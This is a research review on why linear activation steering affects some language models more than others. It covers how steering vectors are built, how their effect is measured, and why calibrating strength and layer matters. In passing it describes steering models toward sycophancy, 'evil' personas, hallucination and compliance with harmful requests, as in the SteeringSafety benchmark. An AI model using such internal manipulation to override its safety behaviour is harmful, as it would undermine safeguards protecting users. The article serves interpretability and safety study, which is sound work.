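# Why language models differ in how well linear activation steering works on them

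## What linear activation steering is and how its effect is measured

Linear activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and doesn't require a different prompt. Researchers have used it to make chat models more or less honest, sycophantic (inclined to flatter the user) or ready to refuse requests. Building a vector takes little compute; Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. But the same method can change one model's behavior a lot and another's hardly at all, and measuring that difference requires a careful definition of what it means for steering to work.

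### Inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a series of layers, each of which revises it. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

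Layers revise an activation by adding to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step like this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The terms a_ℓj are the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and m_ℓ is the output of a small network that processes one token at a time. The running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so a vector inserted at layer 13 remains in later layers unless something cancels it. But those layers also take the altered stream as input, so a simple addition in the middle of the model can have complicated effects at the end.

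After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token, and the process repeats with that token appended to the text.

Developers release models in families, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Models in a family usually share a design and come in several sizes. For example, the Llama 2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. A given size often comes both as a base model, trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, and as a chat or instruction-tuned model, which has had further training called post-training. Two models can differ in family, size and post-training at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which difference affects steering.

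### Building the vector and adding it

The usual recipe is the difference of means. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a vector for short-sightedness, meaning a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later:

1. Take a question with two lettered options, for instance 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.
2. Write it out twice, once ending in the letter of the impatient answer and once in the letter of the patient answer.
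3. Run the model on both texts and record the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer.
4. Subtract the patient activation from the impatient one.
5. Repeat for a few hundred questions and average the differences.

In symbols, with x_i for the question, y_i⁺ for the answer that shows the target behaviour and y_i⁻ for the one that does not:

v = (1/n) Σ_i [h(x_i, y_i⁺) − h(x_i, y_i⁻)]

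The difference-in-means vector is the average activation with the behaviour minus the average without it. Panickssery and colleagues introduced the version with paired texts, called contrastive activation addition. The two texts in a pair differ only in one token, the answer letter, so whatever they have in common cancels out. The letter itself does not cancel, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the target answer. The vector's direction stabilises quickly as examples are added. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples gave vectors pointing in almost exactly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is identical).

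Steering then consists of one addition at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength is α, and a negative α pushes away from the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat about a plan to eat only dessert. With a sycophancy vector at layer 13 and α = 2, the model called the plan a great idea; with α = −2, it explained that such a diet is unhealthy. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it at the last token position. Activation vectors are also much longer in some models than in others, so α is hard to interpret without the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation.

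The equation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that models encode many concepts as directions in activation space, so that moving further along a direction expresses more of the concept. Braun distinguishes a weak form, in which some concepts are encoded approximately this way, from a strong form, in which nearly all are, and considers the strong form almost certainly false. Steering needs only the weak form, but the concept being steered must be one that the model encodes approximately this way.

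### Vectors from other sources

The added vector can also come from a linear probe, a classifier that learns to tell activations with a concept from activations without it. The probe's learned weights form a direction that one can add. A direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well, because a classifier gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary a lot, even when the concept lies partly along them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two uses in three models, matching the side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two were about equal, although Sadeghi and Becker attribute much of this to a mismatch between the texts they used for probing and for steering.

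Function vectors steer a model to perform a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. To find the attention heads that carry the task, Todd and colleagues give the model worked examples with scrambled answers, replace one head's output with its average over correct examples, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They then add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect (ten heads in GPT-J) to get the function vector. Adding each task's vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt. The test included only questions that the model could already answer when given ten examples.

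Sparse autoencoder features can be learned without labelled examples of the concept. A second network learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers then describe what each direction seems to represent. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark on two Gemma 2 models, found that these features were less effective for steering than the difference of means, and that prompting was more effective than either. A poor result with one kind of vector is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard to steer in general.

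### The slope of the logit difference

For questions with two fixed answers, researchers can measure steering without generating any text. They take the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the other answer:

m(x) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A positive m means the model favours the target answer. Tan and colleagues average m over a set of test questions at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fit a line to the averages, and take its slope as the steerability of the behaviour. They prefer logits to probabilities because logits should respond more linearly to changes in the activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) applied the same measure to six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models.

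Suppose, for example, that the average logit difference is −1.0 at strength −1, 0.2 at strength 0 and 1.4 at strength 1. The line rises by 2.4 over two units of strength, so the slope is 1.2. If a single question had these values, the probability of the target answer, counting only the two answers, would rise from 27% to 55% to 80%.

The slope depends on the length of v, so doubling that length doubles the slope even though the model has not changed. If the slope is 1.2 in one model and 0.6 in another, the second model may be harder to steer, or it may only have a shorter vector or a different scale of logits. Sadeghi and Becker avoid part of this problem by comparing directions at strengths that equally disturb next-token predictions on neutral text. However, they set the permitted disturbance separately for each model, so their procedure puts directions on a common scale within a model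 but not across models.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also conceal inputs on which steering backfires. Here are four invented questions that produce exactly the averages above:

| Invented question | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| B | −2.4 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
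| Average | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Question D is an anti-steerable input, meaning that steering moves the model's behaviour away from the target. The bottom row would be the same if all four questions had a slope of 1.2, so anyone planning to rely on the vector would also want to know the slope for each question.

Real data resemble the table more than the uniform case. Braun and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if adding the vector lowers its logit difference. On Llama 2 7B Chat, about a third of inputs were anti-steerable across 36 datasets on the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. This may be partly because the vectors encode something other than the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that some datasets steer better when the target answer is "A" and others when it is "B", even though they had balanced the letters when building the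 vectors.

Tan and colleagues use "steerability" to mean the slope, whereas Braun and colleagues use it to mean both the size of the effect and its reliability across inputs. A comparison of models needs to use the broader definition and state the concept, the method and the measure.

### Labels on free text

Steering can also be measured by letting the steered model write freely, which tests more than a choice between two letters, and having another language model judge the text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labels each text as understeering, success or oversteering. If the prompt asks what machine learning is and the target concept is the use of emojis, an ordinary definition with no emojis is understeering, a sensible definition with some emojis is success, and an endless string of emojis is oversteering. Across 1.4 million steered texts from three small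 models, understeering fell and oversteering rose as the strength increased, so the success rate rose and then fell. The working range is the range of strengths at which the concept appears and the text stays coherent. The study excluded cases in which the unsteered model already showed the concept, because its presence could not be attributed to steering.

Wu and colleagues grade in more detail. Their judge gives separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

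The judge's labels usually match human labels, but they can still be wrong for particular concepts. On a sample of 600 texts, Fan and colleagues found that their labels agreed with human annotation with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports 94% accuracy against human labels for a similar scheme that sorts text into normal, concept-related and corrupted. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a small Gemma 3 model steered towards "evil" at first produced only loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. Such a mistake makes steering appear to take effect at a lower strength than it really does.

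Option probabilities and ratings of free text can disagree about whether steering worked. When Panickssery and colleagues applied their sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B Chat at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the average probability of the sycophantic option was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so the vector had almost no effect on this measure. Yet GPT-4's ratings of free text moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours they tested, including sycophancy. A logit difference can also keep growing at strengths where the model no longer writes sentences. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that they did not test fluency.

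Papers often report separability and linear accessibility alongside these measures. Separability is how clearly activations with and without a concept fall into two groups. Linear accessibility is how well the right answer can be read from a layer using the model's own output matrix. Both describe the unsteered model, so they may predict steerability but do not measure it.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

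People who say that steering "transfers" may have any of three things in mind.

People who say that steering transfers may mean that the method works on another model. To test this, researchers build a new vector from the second model's own activations and measure its effect on that model. The question of why models differ in steerability is about this kind of transfer.

Saying that a steering vector generalises may mean that it works on new inputs to the same model. Tan and colleagues built vectors with ordinary prompts and tested them with system or user messages that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that steered well in the original setting tended to steer well in the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The effects were weaker on average in the new settings.

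Or they may mean that a vector from one model can be used to steer another. Activations in different models have different numbers of dimensions and no common coordinates, so this requires fitting a map between them. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits the map from the two models' output matrices and steers Llama 3 8B with vectors from its 1B and 3B relatives. In most cases the results are similar to those of the 8B model's own vectors. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also maps vectors from smaller to larger models in the same family. Between families, Sadeghi and Becker found that mapped vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Because this figure is a ratio, a mapped vector could score 90% on a model that barely responds to any vector, so a high score does not show that the receiving model is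 easy to steer.

A rank correlation between two models compares only the order of the behaviours, not how strongly steering affects each model. Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for their Llama and Qwen models and found that the behaviours that steered well in one mostly steered well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation would be just as high if every slope in one model were half the corresponding slope in the other.

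## How much models differ under the same steering method

Few studies run the same steering method on several models and report the size of the effect in each. Those that do all find that models differ, but by different amounts, partly because the studies use different steering targets and measures of success.

### Function vectors and task vectors in up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran it because earlier studies had tried their methods on only a handful of models. They used 11 simple word tasks: giving the antonym of a word, the past tense of a verb or the capital of a country, and translating single words between English and four other European languages in both directions.

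Their methods included the function vector and the task vector, which is simpler to build. To make and use a task vector, the researcher gives the model five worked examples, records the activation at one layer, and replaces the model's own activation with it when the model reads a new question without examples. The function-vector results are the closer test of linear steering because a function vector is added to the activation instead of replacing it.

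Da Silva and colleagues scored each vector by dividing two accuracies. The top number is the model's accuracy with the vector and no examples, and the bottom number is the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. This compares each model with itself, so a small model loses nothing for knowing few capitals. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level:

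| Share of five-example accuracy | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of five-example accuracy in a fifth of the pairs. After a search over settings, they reached that level in about half. Task vectors, whose only setting is the layer, reached it in about a third.

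The search covered every layer, eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight counts of attention heads from 2 to 1,024, or about 2,000 combinations for a model with 32 layers. It selected the best combination by its score on the 50 test questions. That score also counts questions that the model would have answered correctly with no examples and no vector. So 52% probably overestimates what a user would get. Even so, a quarter of the pairs never reached half of the five-example accuracy.

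The rise from 20% to 52% means that many of the failures came from unsuitable settings. For example, on the country-capital task, a vector built from 2 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads came close to GPT-J's best score under any setting. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on this task until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512 heads. Testing Mistral only with GPT-J's setting would have led to the conclusion that function vectors do not work on Mistral.

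Larger models did not always do better. Da Silva and colleagues tested task vectors on seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and all seven worked reasonably well. But Gemma 2 27B did especially badly with function vectors, and software changes kept the Gemma 2 family out of the task-vector runs. On average, post-trained models did better than their base versions with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues looked for causes in the models' architecture and training but did not find a clear one.

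The same paper covers a third method, DoLa, which adds no vector. DoLa compares the next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has risen. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, it raised the accuracy of Llama 1 7B from 26% to 32%, made no difference to Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B, and lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Results from one model family may therefore not hold for others, although these results are only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

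### Success rates in 1.4 million steered texts

Fan and colleagues tested only three small models, but with far more concepts. Their dataset, ASTEER, combines 150 concepts with 50 prompts. For each combination they steered at 45 strengths with a difference-of-means vector and at 18 strengths with a probe vector, which makes about 1.4 million texts across the three models. Fifty of the concepts concern format (such as writing in capitals), fifty concern the manner of answering (such as asking a clarifying question), and fifty concern a persona or topic. These are the percentages of texts that their judge labelled a success:

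| Model | Vector | All concepts | Format | Manner | Persona or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.67 | 10.32 | 24.05 | 23.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.69 | 6.88 | 13.15 | 12.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22.17 | 12.21 | 29.66 | 27.00 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23.18 | 14.72 | 29.83 | 26.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16.08 | 9.15 | 20.58 | 19.54 |
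| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18.41 | 10.37 | 24.51 | 21.75 |

Qwen3-1.7B scores higher than Llama-3.2-3B with difference-of-means vectors (18.67% vs. 16.08%) but lower with probe vectors (10.69% vs. 18.41%), so which of the two is easier to steer depends on the kind of vector. The reversal appears in all three groups of concepts, so a few odd concepts are unlikely to explain it. Gemma scores highest with both kinds of vector.

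The type of concept mattered at least as much as the model. In every row, steering succeeded roughly half as often for format concepts as for the others. A fixed vector probably can't produce some of these formats, such as an answer with exactly three bullet points, and Fan and colleagues kept such cases on purpose.

All the rates look low, apparently because they pool every strength tested, including strengths far too weak or far too strong. Fan and colleagues do not say so outright, but they cite the overall rates as evidence that success stays low throughout the range of strengths, which makes sense only if the rates cover the whole range.

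Pooling results across steering strengths makes it harder to compare models. Suppose two models both succeed on 80% of texts within their working range and fail outside it. If 10 of the 45 strengths fall within the first model's range and 5 within the second's, their pooled success rates are 18% and 9%, even though both models would succeed on 80% of texts at the right strength for each. The second model might have a narrower range, which is a real difference, or the strengths tested might just suit it poorly.

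This matters because the useful strengths differed widely. On Qwen and Gemma, probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did for a similar effect. On Llama, probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed on the other two models. The pooled rates also leave out cases where a model already showed the concept without steering, and these cases differ between models. A better measure for comparing models would be the share of prompts for which at least one strength works, provided the strengths cover each model's working range equally well.

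Probe vectors do slightly better than the difference of means in two of the three ASTEER models and worse in the third, Qwen3-1.7B. This is also a little surprising, because Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results would lead one to expect probe vectors to do worse. The two studies used different concepts and chose strengths differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the effect of using a probe vector instead of the difference of means varies from model to model.

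### Steering safety-related behaviour

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of safety-related behaviour first called SteeringControl, shows the same dependence on method. It uses five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards complying with harmful requests, hallucinating less (making fewer unsupported statements) and showing less social bias. It uses 17 datasets to measure both the intended effect and the side effects on other behaviour.

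Three of the five methods add a vector. The other two remove a direction from the activations, and they worked most consistently on harmful requests and bias. The headline results are therefore less informative about additive steering than they seem.

Models differ most clearly in how steering affects their tendency to invent answers to factual questions. Contrastive activation addition and a method that adds the direction along which activations vary most each improved Llama's score by 50% relative to its unsteered score. No method had much effect on this behaviour in Gemma or Qwen.

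On bias, the order of the models depends on the method. Siu and colleagues report the intended effect divided by the average size of the side effects:

| Method, steering against bias | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | −0.41 | 4.14 | −0.05 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 7.05 | 1.40 | 8.70 |

Linear artificial tomography takes the main direction of variation among differences between randomly paired activations, and Siu and colleagues add it at several layers. Llama has the lowest ratio of the three models with this method but by far the highest with contrastive activation addition. A ratio can be high because the side effects are tiny, and no method improved the bias scores by as much as 20%, so these figures are better evidence that Llama's rank reverses than that any model was steered strongly.

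Some of the differences may come from how Siu and colleagues chose steering strengths. They normalised each direction and tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. In a model whose activations have larger norms, the same strength makes a smaller relative change, so the model could look hard to steer because a strength of 3 was too low.

They also discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. For one of the methods that remove a direction, every candidate for making Gemma comply with harmful requests failed this check, so that result is missing. Without the check, steering towards harmful compliance or fewer hallucinations worked at least as well, but side effects rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. A limit on side effects is reasonable for a product, but in a comparison of models it mixes how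 far a model's behaviour can move with how much else changes as a result.

Siu and colleagues also tested two smaller Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Linear artificial tomography had the best ratio for bias at all three sizes. But the ratio for contrastive activation addition went from −0.23 to 1.41 to −0.05 as size increased, so even within one model family, the result at one size poorly predicted the result at the next.

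### More consistent results from steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found much more agreement between models in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, a study of summarisation. They steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They built difference-of-means vectors from about 100 pairs of texts, added them at middle-to-late layers, and asked the models to summarise chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 11 strengths from −5 to 5, usually with 250 documents for each setting.

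Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries at every model size. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. Toxicity was the exception in all the models. In the same Llama model, the toxicity score was 0.00 at strength 1 and only 0.10 at strength 2, by which point the text had deteriorated. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian attribute the weak effect on toxicity to safety training, although they did not compare models with and without it.

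The paper describes the results as "broadly consistent" across the three families. Larger models responded more strongly and stayed coherent at steering strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones. Above a strength of 2, quality fell substantially in every model. The summaries included facts made up to fit the target, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words.

This result is closer to that of Da Silva and colleagues than it looks. Sentiment can shift by degrees, and a partial shift counts as an effect, whereas a function vector must produce exactly the right word. If half of five-example accuracy counts as success, function vectors worked in 76% of pairs after the search, well above 20%. Results could also be "broadly consistent" even if one model responded twice as strongly as another.

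The two studies also overlap only partly in the models they tested. Both included Llama 3 models, but Da Silva and colleagues tested Gemma 2 and earlier Qwen models, while the summarisation study tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. So the poor function-vector result for Gemma 2 27B and the good summaries from Gemma 3 27B came from different methods and different model generations.

The summarisation study is still good evidence against the idea that linear steering fails in whole families of models, because the method worked in all three families even with layers chosen by rule of thumb. The choice of layer may matter fairly little when steering broad properties of a text, though the search by Da Silva and colleagues suggests that it does matter for exact answers.

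### Other evidence on size and specificity

Other studies give mixed evidence for the link between model size and steerability. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports steering 12 models to change which software tool they call. On an artificial list of tools, steering produced the target choice 81–100% of the time in instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, and 27–92% of the time in four smaller ones. The ranges overlap, and steering success did not always increase with size among the larger models. Steering generally worked less well on base models than on instruction-tuned ones, with the smallest gap for Gemma 3 27B.

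The smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, chose the right tool about one time in 15 without steering, which is chance level. The paper reports no effective steering for it. A vector cannot bring out an ability that the model lacks, so this is a different kind of failure from the one this comparison is meant to measure.

*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) used steering for a different goal, adding vectors to help models apply their abilities in English to other languages. This worked on smaller models, but the improvement was less stable and less consistent in larger ones. Larger models may have had less room to improve, because the study measured accuracy, which can rise only a little in a model that already answers well. The summarisation study measured shifts in style, which have no such limit.

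Two models can also respond about equally strongly but for different reasons. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares function vectors with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right function vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the best of four comparison vectors reached only 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, but three comparison vectors scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665, and a random vector scored 0.175.

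The comparison vectors make it doubtful that Qwen's answers change because of the task information in the vector. Without them, Qwen would look moderately steerable, with about two thirds of Llama's effect. Most of the success rates above lack such a control, so some may include effects that almost any structured vector of the same length would produce.

### Which models are missing

The studies show that the same steering recipe can work on one open model and fail on another, and that searching over settings removes many of these failures but not all. They do not support a general ranking of models by steerability, because ASTEER and SteeringSafety both contain pairs of models whose order reverses when the vector changes, and none of the four main comparisons gives every model the same relative dose. The reversals are hard to explain by a fixed property of the model alone, and the concept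 alone does not easily explain why the same method helped against invented answers to factual questions in Llama but did little in Gemma or Qwen.

Recent studies have added steering methods faster than they have added models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on up to 500 concepts and 15 measures, but only in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In both models, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. Methods that used a single layer were applied at layer 20 in both models, even though the larger model has more layers, so the setup isn't designed to isolate the effect of size.

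The largest models in the function-vector and summarisation studies have 70 billion parameters. The summarisation study includes only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. Siu and colleagues required immediate answers of at most 64 tokens, so their results may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading commercial models. Any claim about how steerable those models are must come from the companies that build them or be extrapolated from open models, which are mostly smaller and older.

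## The view that models need different steering strengths and layers

On this view, many models that seem hard to steer have only been steered at the wrong strength or layer. The comparisons above give this some support. Function vectors worked far more often after Da Silva and colleagues searched over settings, and useful strengths in ASTEER differed about twentyfold. When a researcher copies a strength and layer from one model to another, the result may therefore reflect the copied settings more than how steerable the second model is.

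### Relative dose and the angle of the activation

In symbols, the relative dose is:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) defines r as the average length of unsteered activations at the chosen layer. If the added vector αv has length 20, the dose is 0.5 in a model whose activations have length 40 and 0.05 in a model whose activations have length 400. Activation lengths do differ this much between models, in large part because of model design.

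If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, it rotates the activation by arctan(η), which is about 27 degrees in the first model and 3 degrees in the second. The angle matters because most models rescale a copy of the activation to a standard length before each later layer processes it, which preserves the activation's direction but not its length. If the standard length is 1, the rescaled copy has a component along the steering vector of 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second.

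Models also seem to encode concepts in the direction of their activations rather than the length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes on seven models, using either the full activations, the same activations rescaled to length 1, or the lengths alone. For the sentiment of film reviews in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right 92.5% of the time with full activations, 92.4% with rescaled activations and 53.4% with lengths alone, compared with about 50% for guessing. The results were similar for the other models and concepts.

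They also derive the strength needed to reach a given angle. Let v have length 1, let c be the cosine between v and the unsteered activation, and let γ be the cosine wanted after steering. Then:

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The required strength is proportional to the activation's length, r, so an activation ten times as long needs ten times the strength to turn by the same angle. In Gemma 2 9B, activation lengths at the end of the prompt varied by about 53% of their mean, compared with 6–9% in the other six models. A fixed strength therefore turns Gemma's activations by a different angle on each prompt. Length also matters apart from the angle. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations by a large angle, also making them 20% longer considerably improved the model's predictions of ordinary text and barely changed the steering effect.

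Comparing raw steering strengths across models can be very misleading. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports that a strength of 2 in a Llama model and 60 in a Qwen model are the same relative strength and have the same qualitative effects. Part of the gap exists because the compressed number format used for Qwen inflated its activation lengths.

### A size trend that disappeared

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) best demonstrate the calibration problem in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, where they steered 17 models towards concepts such as Paris. They first used a common but uncalibrated procedure, which applied the raw difference of means at one fixed strength and one fixed layer and measured the probability of a single target token. Across five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose steadily with size, which made larger models seem easier to steer.

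But the raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's, with no clear relation to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen then expressed steering strength relative to the activation's length. They chose each model's layer and strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They also measured the log-probability of target words (such as "Eiffel") minus that of control words. The remaining trend was 0.31 units per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so the data no longer show a clear trend, although they do not rule out a moderate one.

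Relative dose did not fully explain the significant trend, because correcting the measure alone also removed it. The fixed layer was also a problem. At two thirds of the model's depth and a dose of 1, the share of concepts that passed all the checks varied between 25% and 88% from one model size to the next. When settings were chosen for each model, the share stayed between 71% and 100%, and every model did best at about 80% of its depth.

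### Why the benefit rises and then falls

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* explains why a dose can be too large as well as too small. The paper's proofs concern a simplified model in which steering acts directly on the activation that produces the logits. In that model, steering with strength α changes the probability of each token z as follows:

p_α(z) ∝ p_0(z) · exp(α · M(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of z in contexts with the concept minus the average in contexts without it, so words typical of the concept have a high M. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average, which eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M. Here is an invented example with three tokens and a vector for joy:

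| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| happy | 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% | 2.2% |
| ecstatic | 2 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% | 97.8% |

The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to 57% to 97% and then levels off, following the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts for the concept as a whole. The probability of "happy" alone rises and then falls. At α = 6 the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time, so the text is useless even though the concept is present.

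Steering also increases the model's error in predicting ordinary text. Near zero, this increase grows with the square of α, so doubling a small strength roughly doubles the gain in the concept but quadruples the added error. Weak steering therefore adds little error relative to the gain. At higher strengths the gain levels off while the error keeps rising, so any score that counts both will peak and then fall. In a real model with a normalisation step before the output, a very large vector outweighs everything else in the activation, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

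Experiments on eleven models mostly matched these shapes, although in some cases punctuation came to dominate the output before the concept did. The theory does not predict the steering strength at which a given model's curve will bend. In the theory, the peak depends on the prompt as well as the vector, which is a reason to expect that even the same relative strength will suit some models better than others.

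### Why the best layer differs

A vector taken from a very early layer may mostly encode wording, because the model has not yet combined the words into the concept. When a vector is added at a very late layer, few layers remain to process it. The useful layers are somewhere in between, and different models may do the same processing at different fractions of their depth.

Raj searched every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find where steering worked best for seven behaviours. The best layers were at 35–52% of the depth in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but at 63–70% in Qwen 2.5. The most common choice in Llama 2 was layer 13. At the same relative depth, that would be layer 11 in Qwen 2.5, well before layers 17 to 19, which worked best in that model.

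Changing the layer also changes the dose, because activation vectors tend to be longer in deeper layers. But the layer matters even at a constant dose. Raj applied a relative dose of 0.20 at seven depths in all four models and measured how much each behaviour's vector changed the other behaviours. The average change was at least twice as large at 42% of the depth as at any other depth tested.

The best layer to steer can differ even between inputs to the same model. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer for an input was on average 3.8 layers from the usual fixed layer in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 layers from it in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Using the best layer for each input raised steerability by 55% on average. This gain is an upper limit because it requires knowing the best layer in advance.

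### Choosing the strength for each activation

The best steering strength may differ between tokens as well as between models. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examined how a model's activations change when a prompt tells it to be, for example, sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens of the answer and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token.

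They therefore trained a small function that reads an activation h and sets the strength for it:

strength = α · max(0, w · h + b)

The numbers w and b are learned, together with the steering vector, so that steering imitates the changes made by the prompt. The overall multiplier α remains adjustable. To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted it until each method's text had a coherence score of 80 out of 100, and then measured how strongly the text expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up):

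| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, difference of means, constant strength | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| One layer, trained vector, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| One layer, trained vector, strength set per activation | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| All layers, trained vectors, constant strength | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All layers, trained vectors, strength set per activation | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

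Setting the strength separately for each activation added about 10 to 12 points in every model when steering was applied at one layer. It made almost no difference when steering was applied at all layers, perhaps because the scores were already close to 100.

The table is good evidence that using a constant strength at a single layer understates how well models can be steered, but weaker evidence that strength explains the differences between them. Qwen is the easiest of the three models to steer in the first row and the hardest in the second, even though the strength is constant in both rows and the main change is the vector.

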